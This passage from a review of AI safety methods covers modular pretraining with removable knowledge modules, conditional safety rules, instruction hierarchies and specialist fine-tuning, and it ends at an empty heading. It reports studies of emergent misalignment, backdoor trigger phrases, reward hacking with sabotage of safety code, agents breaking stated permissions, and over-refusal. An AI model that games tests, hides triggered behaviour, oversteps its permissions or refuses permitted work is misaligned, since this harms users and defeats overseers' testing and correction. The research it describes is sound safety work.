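All these results measure how well a model predicts text. Lower loss generally goes with better performance on tasks, but nobody has asked the GRAM models to answer questions about virology or find a flaw in a program. The researchers did look at which words a model predicts worse after a module is removed. In a sentence about nuclear physics, loss rose on words such as "fission" and "scission" but hardly at all on ordinary words. They chose the sentences to illustrate the effect, so the examples help explain the removal but don't test it further.

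A compute ratio also has no safety threshold. If a model's score on virology falls to 0.6, it might be useless to someone planning an attack, or it might have lost only details that the attacker could look up. Which of these is true could differ between subjects with the same ratio.

The bigger uncertainty is post-training. The GRAM models only continue text, and nobody has yet turned one into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Morrison and colleagues found that they couldn't train their experts by reinforcement learning without unfreezing the shared weights. If GRAM has the same problem, training on worked answers about virology could put some of the knowledge that pretraining had kept out into the shared weights. Without those answers, the assistant might not be able to use its virology module properly. The developer would also have to check that the assistant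 refuses and answers appropriately under every available profile, since switching modules changes the inputs to all the later layers.

The fine-tuning test is small even for a model of 800 million weights. The attacker has half a million tokens, about 1.3% of the text on which the virology module trained, though the researchers let the attacker reuse this text up to 200 times and counted the best result. By comparison, restoring biology to the SGTM model took 92 million tokens. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes its attacker as limited and expects partial recovery with more data, even from filtered models.

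Using GRAM in a commercial model would take a good deal of extra engineering, and the researchers acknowledge that developers may prefer to avoid it. Anthropic has not applied the method to any Claude model and is unsure whether it will.

### Could a model work out what it is missing?

Every method that removes knowledge assumes that the model can't easily get it back. A reader of the LessWrong post by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning and rederive whatever they lack. A capable model without a virology module would still have biology, chemistry and statistics in its core. Given enough time to reason, or papers to read, it might reconstruct much of virology.

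Much weaker models already show a mild version of this. When Ghosal and colleagues retrained a model without a particular Wikipedia article, it could still predict some facts that appeared in no other article. They suggest that the model inferred these from shared knowledge or from a closely related article. Guessing a plausible name or date is much easier than deriving a laboratory method, but the model had only a billion weights and no chance to reason before it answered.

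Someone replied on the same page that the objection applies equally to data filtering, and that both remain worthwhile. If a user feeds a hosted model a large amount of virology, the company can monitor the input and intervene before the model produces dangerous instructions. Rederiving the subject also takes more computing than recalling it, so an attacker is at least no better off than with a model trained on it from the start.

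The point about cost is sound, but cost only slows misuse, and the price of computing tends to fall. Monitoring is a weaker answer. It relies on a classifier to recognise dangerous material, and GRAM is attractive largely because attackers can get past such classifiers. Monitoring would also miss a model that works out dangerous material from harmless inputs, unless it checks the model's reasoning too. There is no monitoring when the model runs on a user's own computer.

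With continual learning, a model updates its weights while in use, so new virology will end up in the core unless someone labels the incoming text and routes it to a module. The developer would have to run GRAM's training procedure for as long as the model is in service. GRAM can still be useful for today's models, whose weights stay fixed between releases, but the objection suggests that the protection will weaken as models get better at reasoning.

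### Deleting modules before an open release

GRAM's modules might be most useful for models whose weights anyone can download. A company that hosts a model can monitor users and correct its mistakes, but it can do neither after an open release. With GRAM, the company could delete the virology and cybersecurity modules before publishing the rest, and users could not switch the deleted modules back on.

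Anthropic's chief executive raised this possibility cautiously in a statement of 27 July 2026, *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on such models and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In his view, that testing should determine whether the risks of open models can be reduced. He wrote that there may be promising methods for making them safer, and gave the modular training research by AE Studio and Anthropic as an example. The statement does not include a plan for Anthropic to release a model in this way.

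AE Studio (2026) made a stronger claim in a press release ten days later. Its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, who is also one of the GRAM researchers, argued that nobody can trick a model into revealing knowledge that its weights don't contain. He added that the released model behaved as if it had never learned the material, even after simulated attacks. "Released" here can only mean a research model with its modules deleted. The comparison with filtered models supports the claim about behaviour, but only for a text-prediction test and a small attack. However, the shared weights updated on about half of the sensitive batches in these experiments, so saying that they contain none of the knowledge is too strong.

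The press release also presents GRAM as a way to avoid choosing between publishing a full model and withholding it. That would work for subjects that a developer can name in advance and separate from the rest. Cybersecurity may be a poor candidate, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skills as writing the program, and no developer would remove programming from a general model.

A developer might also try to serve both kinds of user by publishing the core and keeping the modules on its own servers for vetted customers. The modules would then need at least as much protection as any other secret weights. In the 800-million-weight model, each module is about a sixteenth of the model's total size. Anyone who obtained the virology module could attach it to the public core and have the full virology model without any fine-tuning.

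## Training one model to follow different safety rules

GRAM changes what a model can do by changing which weights run. But two operators often want the same abilities and differ only in how the model should use them. For example, a tutoring company that marks biology homework and a hospital pharmacy both need a model that understands medicines, but they want different answers to a question about doses. Conditional safety training serves both by teaching one model to follow whatever safety rules appear in its context, usually in the system prompt, which is text the operator places before the conversation.

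### One request with two correct answers

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model which response $y$ to give to a request $x$. Conditional training adds the rules $s$, so the model learns the probabilities

$$p(y \mid x, s).$$

Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol a person can take in a day. The training data would contain this request at least twice:

| Rules in the system prompt | Response that training favours | Response that training disfavours |
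|---|---|---|
| Tutor for children aged 8 to 12. Explain how medicines work, but give no doses. | Explains that the safe amount depends on age and weight, and tells the child to ask a parent or pharmacist | States the adult limit |
| Assistant for hospital pharmacists. Answer questions about doses in full. | Gives the usual adult limit of 4 grams in 24 hours and lists the patients who need less | Tells the user to ask a pharmacist |

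Because the request is the same in both rows, a model can't tell from its wording which response is correct. A model that ignores the rules can at best give each favoured response a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ per example. A model that uses the rules might give the correct response a probability of 0.99, for a loss of about 0.01. Training therefore pushes the model towards using the rules.

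Without such pairs, the model could learn to ignore the rules. For example, if the tutor's rules appeared only with questions about doses and the pharmacist's only with harmless questions, the model could learn to refuse all questions about doses. The tutor's training examples also need to include full answers, such as an explanation of how a painkiller works, or the model may learn to refuse all medical questions in that setting.

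### Control tokens in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a much simpler kind of context. They trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens of text. In one experiment, a classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" control token before it, depending on the score. The model learned to predict all the text, including the toxic sentences. To generate text, the researchers gave the model the "good" token first.

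The average toxicity of the model's output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Performance on standard tests stayed about the same. Fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model with the same control tokens reduced toxicity much less.

These tokens are fixed labels for one distinction that the developer chooses before pretraining, whereas a developer can add MOSAIC's learned tokens to a finished model. An operator who later wanted a rule about gambling would have no token for it. The model also learned what follows the "bad" token, so it could still write toxic text.

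### Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's

An operator's rules are of little use if a user can cancel them by asking. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models often gave the developer's instructions no more priority than text from users or web pages. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system prompt first, the user's messages second and the output of tools last, using two kinds of example:

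- For instructions that agree, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces and placed the pieces at different levels. The correct response was the one that the whole request would have received.
- For instructions that conflict, the correct response was usually the one that the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. If no useful response was possible, the model learned to refuse.

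Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained none. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

OpenAI has since added a level for outside developers, between its own system message and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the responses that the higher-ranked instructions leave open, and let $C_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at level $i$. Then

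$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a child asks the tutor to explain painkillers in Spanish, the tutor can satisfy both the child and the developer, so it answers in Spanish. If the child asks for a dose in Spanish, no response can satisfy both. The formula, read literally, then ignores the child's whole message, including the harmless request for Spanish. A good tutor would refuse to give the dose but still reply in Spanish.

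The OpenAI team trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple conflicts between instructions, such as a developer requiring a fixed output format and a user trying to change it, where a program can check the response. With written safety rules in the system prompt, the trained model gave unsafe responses 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original GPT-5-Mini, and remained about as helpful. Its scores on hard science and mathematics questions did not fall. As with BAR, the model got worse at open-ended conversation. Its win rate in ordinary chat against an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

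When the researchers left out the training tasks that penalised needless refusals, average helpfulness on the safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61, while the safety score rose by less than two points. Training a model to obey restrictions therefore seems to cause over-refusal unless the data also contains requests that look forbidden but aren't.

### Safety rules in plain language

Ranking instructions determines whose rules take priority, but the model must also apply those rules correctly. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow detailed safety rules written in plain language. The rules for a game studio, for example, permit slurs, threats and graphic fights with blood and dead bodies, but not severed limbs.

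The researchers built their training data in five steps:

1. Sort about 40,000 requests from two public datasets by type of risk, using eight categories such as violence and privacy violations.
2. Pair each request with four sets of rules, which between them permit none, some or all of the risks in the request, or a different mix. Eight categories give $2^8 = 256$ combinations, and ten templates turn each combination into text in different ways.
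3. Collect several responses to each pair from GPT-4o and from a copy of GPT-4o whose refusals the researchers had removed by fine-tuning.
4. Use a language model to label the risks in each response and judge whether it answers the request. Then compute an error score, which adds a small penalty $\alpha$ for each permitted risk, a large penalty $\beta$ for each forbidden risk and a medium penalty $\gamma$ for not answering.
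5. Pair a response that contains no forbidden risk with one that has a higher error. Fine-tune the model on the better responses, then train it on the pairs with direct preference optimization.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, and a user asks for a fight scene. Three possible responses would have these errors:

| Response | Rules that permit only violence | Rules that permit no risks |
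|---|---|---|
| A violent scene | 0.1 | 3 |
| A violent scene with sexual content | 3.1 | 6 |
| A refusal | 1 | 1 |

The model learns to prefer the violent scene to the refusal under the first set of rules, and the reverse under the second. A forbidden risk always scores worse than a refusal, so the model should refuse if it can't answer within the rules. The small penalty for permitted risks discourages it from adding violence that the request doesn't need.

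### Results on familiar and unfamiliar rules

To test the models, Zhang and colleagues scored each response for helpfulness, $h$, from 0 to 1, and gave it $f = 1$ if it followed the rules or $f = -1$ if it broke them. The CoSA-Score for $n$ requests is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i f_i.$$

A refusal counts as zero whether or not it was justified, so the score doesn't measure over-refusal directly. It can also hide differences that matter to an operator. On ten requests, a model scores 0.4 if it answers four perfectly and refuses six, but also if it answers six perfectly, refuses two and breaks the rules in two fully helpful answers.

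The researchers left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of the training data to test rules on unfamiliar subjects. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Familiar rules: score | Helpful, follows rules (%) | Helpful, breaks rules (%) | Unfamiliar rules: score | Helpful, follows rules (%) | Helpful, breaks rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 0.182 | 23.7 | 2.0 | 0.091 | 14.7 | 2.9 |
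| Rules and five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 28.6 | 1.8 | 0.141 | 20.2 | 3.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.238 | 47.5 | 17.2 | 0.189 | 40.4 | 15.8 |
| Full training | 0.408 | 52.0 | 5.2 | 0.293 | 42.8 | 8.0 |

On unfamiliar rules, full training nearly tripled the share of responses that were helpful and followed the rules, but it also nearly tripled the share that were helpful and broke them. The main change was that the model answered more often, since about 16% of its helpful answers broke the rules both before and after training. Still, it did learn to apply the rules. By comparison, a version of Llama with its refusals removed and the same rules in its prompt broke them in three quarters of its helpful answers.

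The "unfamiliar" rules covered new subjects, but the researchers wrote them from templates, as they did the training rules. Their other test set, CoSApien, is more realistic. Specialists wrote detailed rules for five organisations, with 40 requests for each, and a person judged the responses. The trained model answered 77% of requests helpfully and within the rules, and broke the rules on 8%. For a less restrictive Llama model with rules and examples in its prompt, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%. One publisher's rules for Arab and Islamic regions prohibited alcohol. When a user asked for a story about opening a bar, the trained model wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea. Rule-breaking was most common on requests that the rules only partly permitted.

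The training reduced the model's abilities only slightly. The average over four ability tests fell from 75.2 to 74.3, and the largest drop was in conversation, from 83.6 to 81.9. General safety scores stayed at about 98.7.

The second training stage seems essential. The researchers had to skip it for GPT-4o because OpenAI offered only supervised fine-tuning, and the share of helpful but rule-breaking answers under unfamiliar rules rose from 1.8% to 16.5%.

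### Later methods

*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a model that makes an explicit decision about how to handle a request. It first names the type of risk, then looks up what the operator's rules prescribe for that type, which may be to comply, to redirect the user to something safer or to refuse. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 573,000 examples that it had mostly labelled and answered itself.

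On CoSApien, PACT scored 0.680, compared with 0.648 for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. These scores aren't comparable with Zhang's, because Si and colleagues used automated judges and left out requests that the rules permitted only in part. On five types of risk that were absent from its training, PACT averaged 0.557, compared with 0.425 for the next best model, gpt-oss-20b. The whole lead came from requests that the rules told the model to answer, where PACT scored 0.885 and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.541. On requests that called for redirection, PACT scored 0.228 and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.309.

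A version trained without the naming and lookup steps scored only 0.234 on the new risks. Those steps also make errors easier to trace, since a developer can see whether the model misjudged the request or misread the rules. However, they lengthen every response, and a wrong label at the start leads to the wrong action. The main results include no tests of mathematics, code or general knowledge, so PACT's alignment tax is unknown.

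In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to the reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. Their reward model takes the safety rules as input along with the response. To teach it degrees of strictness, they wrote pairs of rules on the same subject, one stricter than the other. They kept a pair only if a statistical test showed that the stricter rule also caught more than 95% of what the looser one caught, but when they checked 100 of these pairs by hand, only 85% had the intended order. The reward model's F1 score was 94.6% on CoSApien but 75.8% on another benchmark, DynaBench. These scores measure how well it judges finished responses, which is easier than writing them.

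The same approach can teach a model to respect limits on its actions. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gave models tasks with stated permissions. Under restricted permissions, the starting model finished the task without a violation in 72.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only task performance reduced this to 25.0%, even though the model could read the restrictions. Adding a penalty for violations to the reward raised it to 91.7%, and the model still used extra resources when its permissions allowed them. All three versions reached the minimum goal every time, so none of the violations were necessary.

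### What each approach costs when a rule changes

An operator could also write the rules into the prompt of an ordinary model, or train a separate model for each setting.

| Approach | Work before the first use | Work when a rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt of an ordinary model | Write the rules and test the model | Edit the text and test again |
| One model trained to follow written rules | One large training run on many sets of rules, then as above | Edit the text and test again, with more training if the model handles the new rule badly |
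| A separate model for each setting | Collect data, train and test for every setting | Revise the data, retrain and test every model that the rule affects |

If a new law on gambling affects twenty operators, a developer using separate models needs twenty training runs, while a developer using either of the other approaches needs twenty edits. All three approaches require twenty rounds of testing, because a rule that works in a game studio's prompt may conflict with something in a school's.

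Prompting needs the fewest resources but is the least reliable option. In the MOSAIC experiments, prompted models missed more forbidden requests with each added rule. Peng and colleagues also found a loss of general ability, with Llama-3.1-8B's broad knowledge score falling from 55.2 to 52.7 when the prompt contained three rules. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews earlier results in which stating in the prompt which instructions take priority helped little. More capable models may do better, but Zhang and colleagues found that adding the rules to GPT-4o-mini's prompt lowered its CoSA-Score from 0.281 to 0.251.

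Newer methods reduce the work of training separate models by generating training data from a written policy. *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports better safety on three models, with general ability largely intact and an 88.8% compliance rate in its over-refusal comparison. *SpecAlign* (2026) aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ten different specifications. The share of unsafe answers fell from 59.3% to 42.4% with the best specification and did not fall with the worst. None of the ten lowered the three ability scores. But most of the percentages are multiples of 1/59, so each test probably had only 59 requests, and the gap between the best and worst specifications would be ten answers.

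Conditional training is therefore most attractive to a company with many operators whose rules change often. A single operator with stable rules gains little from a model that can also follow other operators' rules.

### False and ambiguous contexts

Conditional training makes the model depend on its context, and the context may be wrong. The instruction hierarchy offers some protection if a child tells the tutor that she is a pharmacist, because her claim ranks below the operator's rules. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a separate level for each user's settings and permissions, between the developer's instructions and the user's messages. Permissions can then come from the operator's records, so the model has no reason to accept them from the conversation.

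The hierarchy can't help if the operator's own text is false. Suppose a service for pharmacists lets anyone register, and its system prompt describes every user as a pharmacist. When a real pharmacist and an impostor ask the same question, the model receives the same $x$ and $s$, so $p(y \mid x, s)$ is the same for both. Training can't change this, so the impostor gets the same full answer as the pharmacist.

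Zhang and colleagues suggest verifying users outside the model. Only authorised people, such as a company's safety experts, may propose rules. The provider reviews the rules, changes them if necessary, and gives the company's users an interface with those rules built in. End users never get direct access to the controllable model. The protection therefore depends on how well the company's login system and the provider's review work. Reviewing rules is manageable for a provider with a few large customers, but much harder for one with many thousands of small ones.

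Rules can also be accurate but unclear. The game studio's ban on severed limbs leaves open whether a surgeon in a war game may describe an amputation. A hospital may write its assistant's rules as if every user were a member of staff, although patients use the same terminal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is also limited to standards that people can put into words, and many social norms are unwritten.

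### Conflicting rules and fixed limits

When rules conflict, a ranking helps only if the model applies it correctly. *IH-Challenge* training raised the score for conflicts between a developer and a user from 0.83 to 0.95, but the score for conflicts between OpenAI's system message and a developer stayed at 0.86. The second kind matters more here because it arises when an operator's rules go beyond what the provider allows. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how the user's instructions relate to the system prompt before answering, which may help with subtler conflicts.

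Two rules at the same level are harder to reconcile. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI wrote a prompt for a monitoring model in which the later of two equally ranked instructions takes precedence. That makes sense when a user changes her mind, but with safety rules, the order of two paragraphs could decide whether a restriction applies. PACT instead uses a fixed order of priority among its three actions when a request falls under several rules.

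Developers can also set limits that apply in every context and cannot be relaxed. PACT has a global policy on subjects such as child sexual exploitation, terrorism and biological weapons. The model checks this policy first, and if it finds a match, it does not check the operator's rules. The training data includes examples in which an operator tries to permit one of these subjects and the correct action is to refuse.

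The policy that Si and colleagues call non-overridable is a learned behaviour and sometimes fails. In their own test, 99.4% of responses to requests that triggered the policy were safe. On CoSApien the figure was 83.3%, although few requests there triggered it. They also chose to have the model redirect users instead of simply refusing, which raised helpfulness from 0.17 to 0.26 on public safety tests but lowered the share of safe responses from 98.4% to 95.9%. For requests about weapons, a provider would probably prefer a plain refusal. The researchers accept that the boundary between global and adjustable rules is sometimes unclear, and that adding global rules leaves operators less flexibility.

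Like every other form of conditional training, fixed limits leave the knowledge in the weights. Zhang's method also trains the model to write violent or sexual material when the rules permit it. Si and colleagues recommend using their permissive setting only under institutional oversight, with audits of operators' custom rules. Conditional training, like a detachable safety part, is better suited to moderate risks on a hosted service than to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

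## Fine-tuning a whole model for one setting

When an operator's rules rarely change, the operator or the model's developer can fine-tune a complete copy of the model for that one setting, instead of relying on the model to read the rules correctly. Every weight in the copy can change, so it can specialise further than a model with a small adapter. But it can also lose more of the abilities that the new data doesn't cover, and more of the safe behaviour that nobody meant to alter.

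### Specialising only part of the model

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Speciality and Versatility*, measured the loss of ability and tried to limit it. They worked mainly with Chinese-Alpaca-Pro, a chat model for Chinese, and fine-tuned separate copies on finance, law, mathematics and answering questions from a supplied text. They define speciality as a copy's score on the task it was fine-tuned for, and versatility as its average score on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

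Their method, CoFiTune, first searches for the part of the model that can learn the new task with the least damage. For the finance task on a model with 13 billion weights and 40 layers, the search took twelve trial runs:

1. Train 20 neighbouring layers and freeze the rest. Layers 11 to 30 gave the best sum of speciality and versatility.
2. Repeat with blocks of ten layers. Layers 11 to 20 did best.
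3. Within those ten layers, train only the attention weights, only the feed-forward networks, or only one of the two main matrices in each feed-forward network. Training the whole feed-forward networks did best.

The search ended in the second quarter of the layers for all four tasks, on both the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models. The researchers then used the same quarter, without searching again, on a 33-billion-parameter model and two models from another family, and CoFiTune again had the highest combined score. Training the bottom quarter of the layers, especially their feed-forward networks, damaged versatility most.

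A second stage protects individual neurons and attention heads within the chosen layers. The researchers ran each training example through the model twice, switching off a different random selection of units each time. A unit counts as important if it strongly affects the difference between the two sets of predictions. If unit $i$ has importance $I_i$ between 0 and 1, training uses

$$\tilde g_i = (1 - I_i)\,g_i$$

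in place of the ordinary gradient $g_i$. A unit with importance 0.9 receives a tenth of its usual gradient, and one with importance 0.1 receives nine tenths.

The table gives results for the 13-billion-weight model. Averaging here means mixing the weights from before and after full fine-tuning.

| Method | Finance: speciality | Finance: versatility | Mathematics: speciality | Mathematics: versatility |
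|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.520 | 0.076 | 0.520 |
| All weights | 0.476 | 0.401 | 0.140 | 0.451 |
| LoRA | 0.418 | 0.480 | 0.084 | 0.479 |
| Averaging | 0.431 | 0.485 | 0.100 | 0.507 |
| CoFiTune | 0.435 | 0.495 | 0.112 | 0.513 |

Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that CoFiTune reached 91.4% of the finance score that full fine-tuning achieved. That sounds better than it is, because the model already reached 79% of that score before any training. Measured by improvement, CoFiTune achieved 59% of the gain from full fine-tuning in finance and 56% in mathematics. In return it avoided about four fifths of the lost versatility in finance and nine tenths in mathematics. (The paper's text says the finance model kept 98.1% of its versatility, but the scores give 95.1%.)

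The value of that tradeoff depends on the setting. The combined score weights speciality and versatility equally, but a bank whose staff ask only about finance might reasonably prefer full fine-tuning. Averaging also came close to CoFiTune on both tasks and needs no search. The neuron-level stage contributed little. Without it, versatility after finance training was 0.491 instead of 0.495, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing the right layers.

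The researchers didn't compare CoFiTune with mixing general examples into the training data, leaving that for later work. Their instruction-following test measures the probability the model assigns to a set of reference answers, so it could miss a decline in the quality of the text the model generates. They also didn't test safety, and a layer that is safe to train for finance may still matter for refusals.

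A more recent and much more capable model shows a similar loss of ability, though only within its own subject. In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol with further training for security research. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known software flaws into working attacks and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test that requires an open-ended search of a program and a written report. OpenAI thinks this is because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

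Sol also did better on a harder test of attacks against V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, when both models had the standard 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that the specialist won every test, but OpenAI's account contradicts this.) The announcement has no scores for conversation, mathematics or other unrelated tasks, so it is unclear how much versatility the specialist lost overall. But writing a thorough report is a general skill, and the specialist seems to have lost some of it while learning to find flaws.

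### Narrow bad examples and broad bad behaviour

Guo and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples could undo most of a model's refusals. The damage can spread well beyond refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of programming help. In every example, the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention the flaw. The examples contain no other bad behaviour.

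The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended violence or fraud, and others argued that AI should dominate people. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The researchers had picked these eight questions partly because the answers varied so much, and the rate of misaligned answers was lower on a larger set of questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

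Several control experiments changed the context and kept the code the same or nearly so:

| Training data | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, supplied without a warning | about 20% |
| Secure code | almost none |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for teaching | almost none |
| Insecure code after a trigger phrase, secure code otherwise; tested without the phrase | under 0.1% |
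| The same model, tested with the phrase | about 50% |

The teaching control is the most informative. The assistant's half of each example is identical to the original, but the user's half now explains that the code is for something like a computer security class. Writing insecure code therefore makes the model misaligned only when doing so betrays the user.

A rough calculation shows why one sentence from the user could make so much difference. Suppose there are two explanations for the assistant's behaviour in the training data, a malicious assistant and an ordinary one, with starting odds of 1 to 100,000. A malicious assistant slips in a flaw half the time, and an ordinary one does so by mistake 1% of the time, so each flawed example multiplies the odds of malice by 50. After three examples they are

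$$\frac{50^3}{100{,}000} = 1.25,$$

and malice has become the likelier explanation. If the user asked for flawed code, both kinds of assistant would supply it nearly every time. Each example then multiplies the odds by about 1, and 6,000 of them change nothing. Training by gradients doesn't compute odds like this, but the experiments came out as if something similar were happening.

The trigger experiment is more troubling for anyone who has to test a fine-tuned model. Without the phrase, the model looked as safe as the original. Suppose that a phrase of this kind occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts and the operator tests the model on 1,000. The chance that even one test includes the phrase is

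$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 10\%.$$

Someone would have to plant such a phrase deliberately, and most operators have no reason to expect that. But an ordinary feature of the training data, such as a file format or a fixed system prompt, could accidentally become a trigger in the same way.

An operator is also unlikely to fine-tune on covertly bad code on purpose. They are more likely to use a harmful dataset that nobody has checked closely, such as a company's old support transcripts in which staff misled customers. Updating all the weights isn't necessarily riskier here than training low-rank adapters, since covertly bad code did far more damage to Qwen2.5 through adapters.

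### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The teaching control suggests a way to handle training data that a developer can't clean. In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Two groups, one led by Tan and the other by Wichers, published the method in October 2025.

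Tan and colleagues used training examples in which the assistant always answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples teaches both habits. When the researchers added to every example an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still mostly answered in English when the instruction was absent. Similarly, training on insecure code caused much less emergent misalignment when the examples included an instruction describing the assistant as malicious and evil.

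The likely reason is that the instruction leaves training with less to change. Take a model with two possible responses, one with the bad trait and one without. Training on the bad response pushes the model towards it with a strength of

$$1 - p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that response. An untouched model might give it 1% of the time, for a push of 0.99. If the instruction alone raises the probability to 90%, the push is 0.1. The model has already explained the bad responses by the instruction, so training has little reason to alter how it behaves in general.

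MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test program report success without solving the problem. It then behaved badly in other ways, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

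That result also shows the limit of inoculation, which stops a trait from spreading to other settings but doesn't stop the model from learning it. Training made the model more likely to cheat under one instruction, and the weights that produce the cheating are still in the model. An operator who forgets to remove the instruction, or a user who types something like it, might bring the trait back.

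The same Anthropic study gives a reason to take this seriously, though its evidence comes from a different remedy. After ordinary safety training on chat requests, the model behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, where it used tools and worked through several steps. The training had made the misbehaviour depend on context, much as the trigger phrase did in the experiment by Betley and colleagues.

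A proper test for a dormant trait would start with ordinary chat questions and move step by step towards the training data. For a model trained on code, the tester might ask the same questions inside a programming task, then add the original system prompt, then add reworded versions of the inoculating instruction. If bad answers become more common as the prompts get closer to the training data, the trait is dormant rather than gone. This matters more for a specialised copy than for a general assistant, because a programming company's copy mostly handles requests that resemble its training data. Good results on general chat questions are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

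### OpenAI's models for vetted defenders

OpenAI has used whole-model fine-tuning for the opposite purpose, to make a model refuse less in one setting. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) lists four such models, released in April, June, August and November 2026. All four are for people who defend computer systems. A defender may have to break into a server to test it, and a model that refuses to help attackers will often refuse to help defenders too.

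The April model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the model refused legitimate security work less often and gained skills such as analysing a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI offered it first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Its wider access programme, which had begun in February with automated identity checks, was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

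By August, OpenAI had split access between two tiers of a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level safeguards that screen ordinary users' security requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red gives defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI has trained to refuse less. This second tier needs separate approval, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Daybreak Red*.

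OpenAI tested how often each arrangement carried out a set of advanced requests:

| Model and access | Requests completed (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0 |

Removing the external safeguards gained half a percentage point, and changing the weights gained another 93 percentage points. Nearly all the refusals on these requests therefore came from what Sol had learned in training, and no change to the software around it would have made it useful for them. Fine-tuning can also fall short of its aim. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber, released two months earlier, still refused persistently, and OpenAI says the August model was a response.

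These figures aren't necessarily rates of over-refusal, because OpenAI doesn't say that the test requests came from defenders. It describes an internal set of requests about chaining attacks together, getting around logins, gaining higher privileges on a machine and "other advanced cybersecurity scenarios", but doesn't say how many there were or who wrote them. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* does present them as requests that defenders usually make.

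One published example is a request for a complete macOS tool that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Both a thief and someone hired to test a company's laptops might want such a tool. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Refusing this request from an anonymous user is arguably correct, so a low score for the general model is partly a sign that its safety training worked. The score also counts responses and doesn't show whether they were correct.

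TechRadar said it could not independently verify the figures. To repeat the test, an outside group would need the requests and approved access. The gap between 2% and 95% is unlikely to be an accident of the sample, but its exact size depends on how OpenAI chose the requests.

### How often models refuse real defenders

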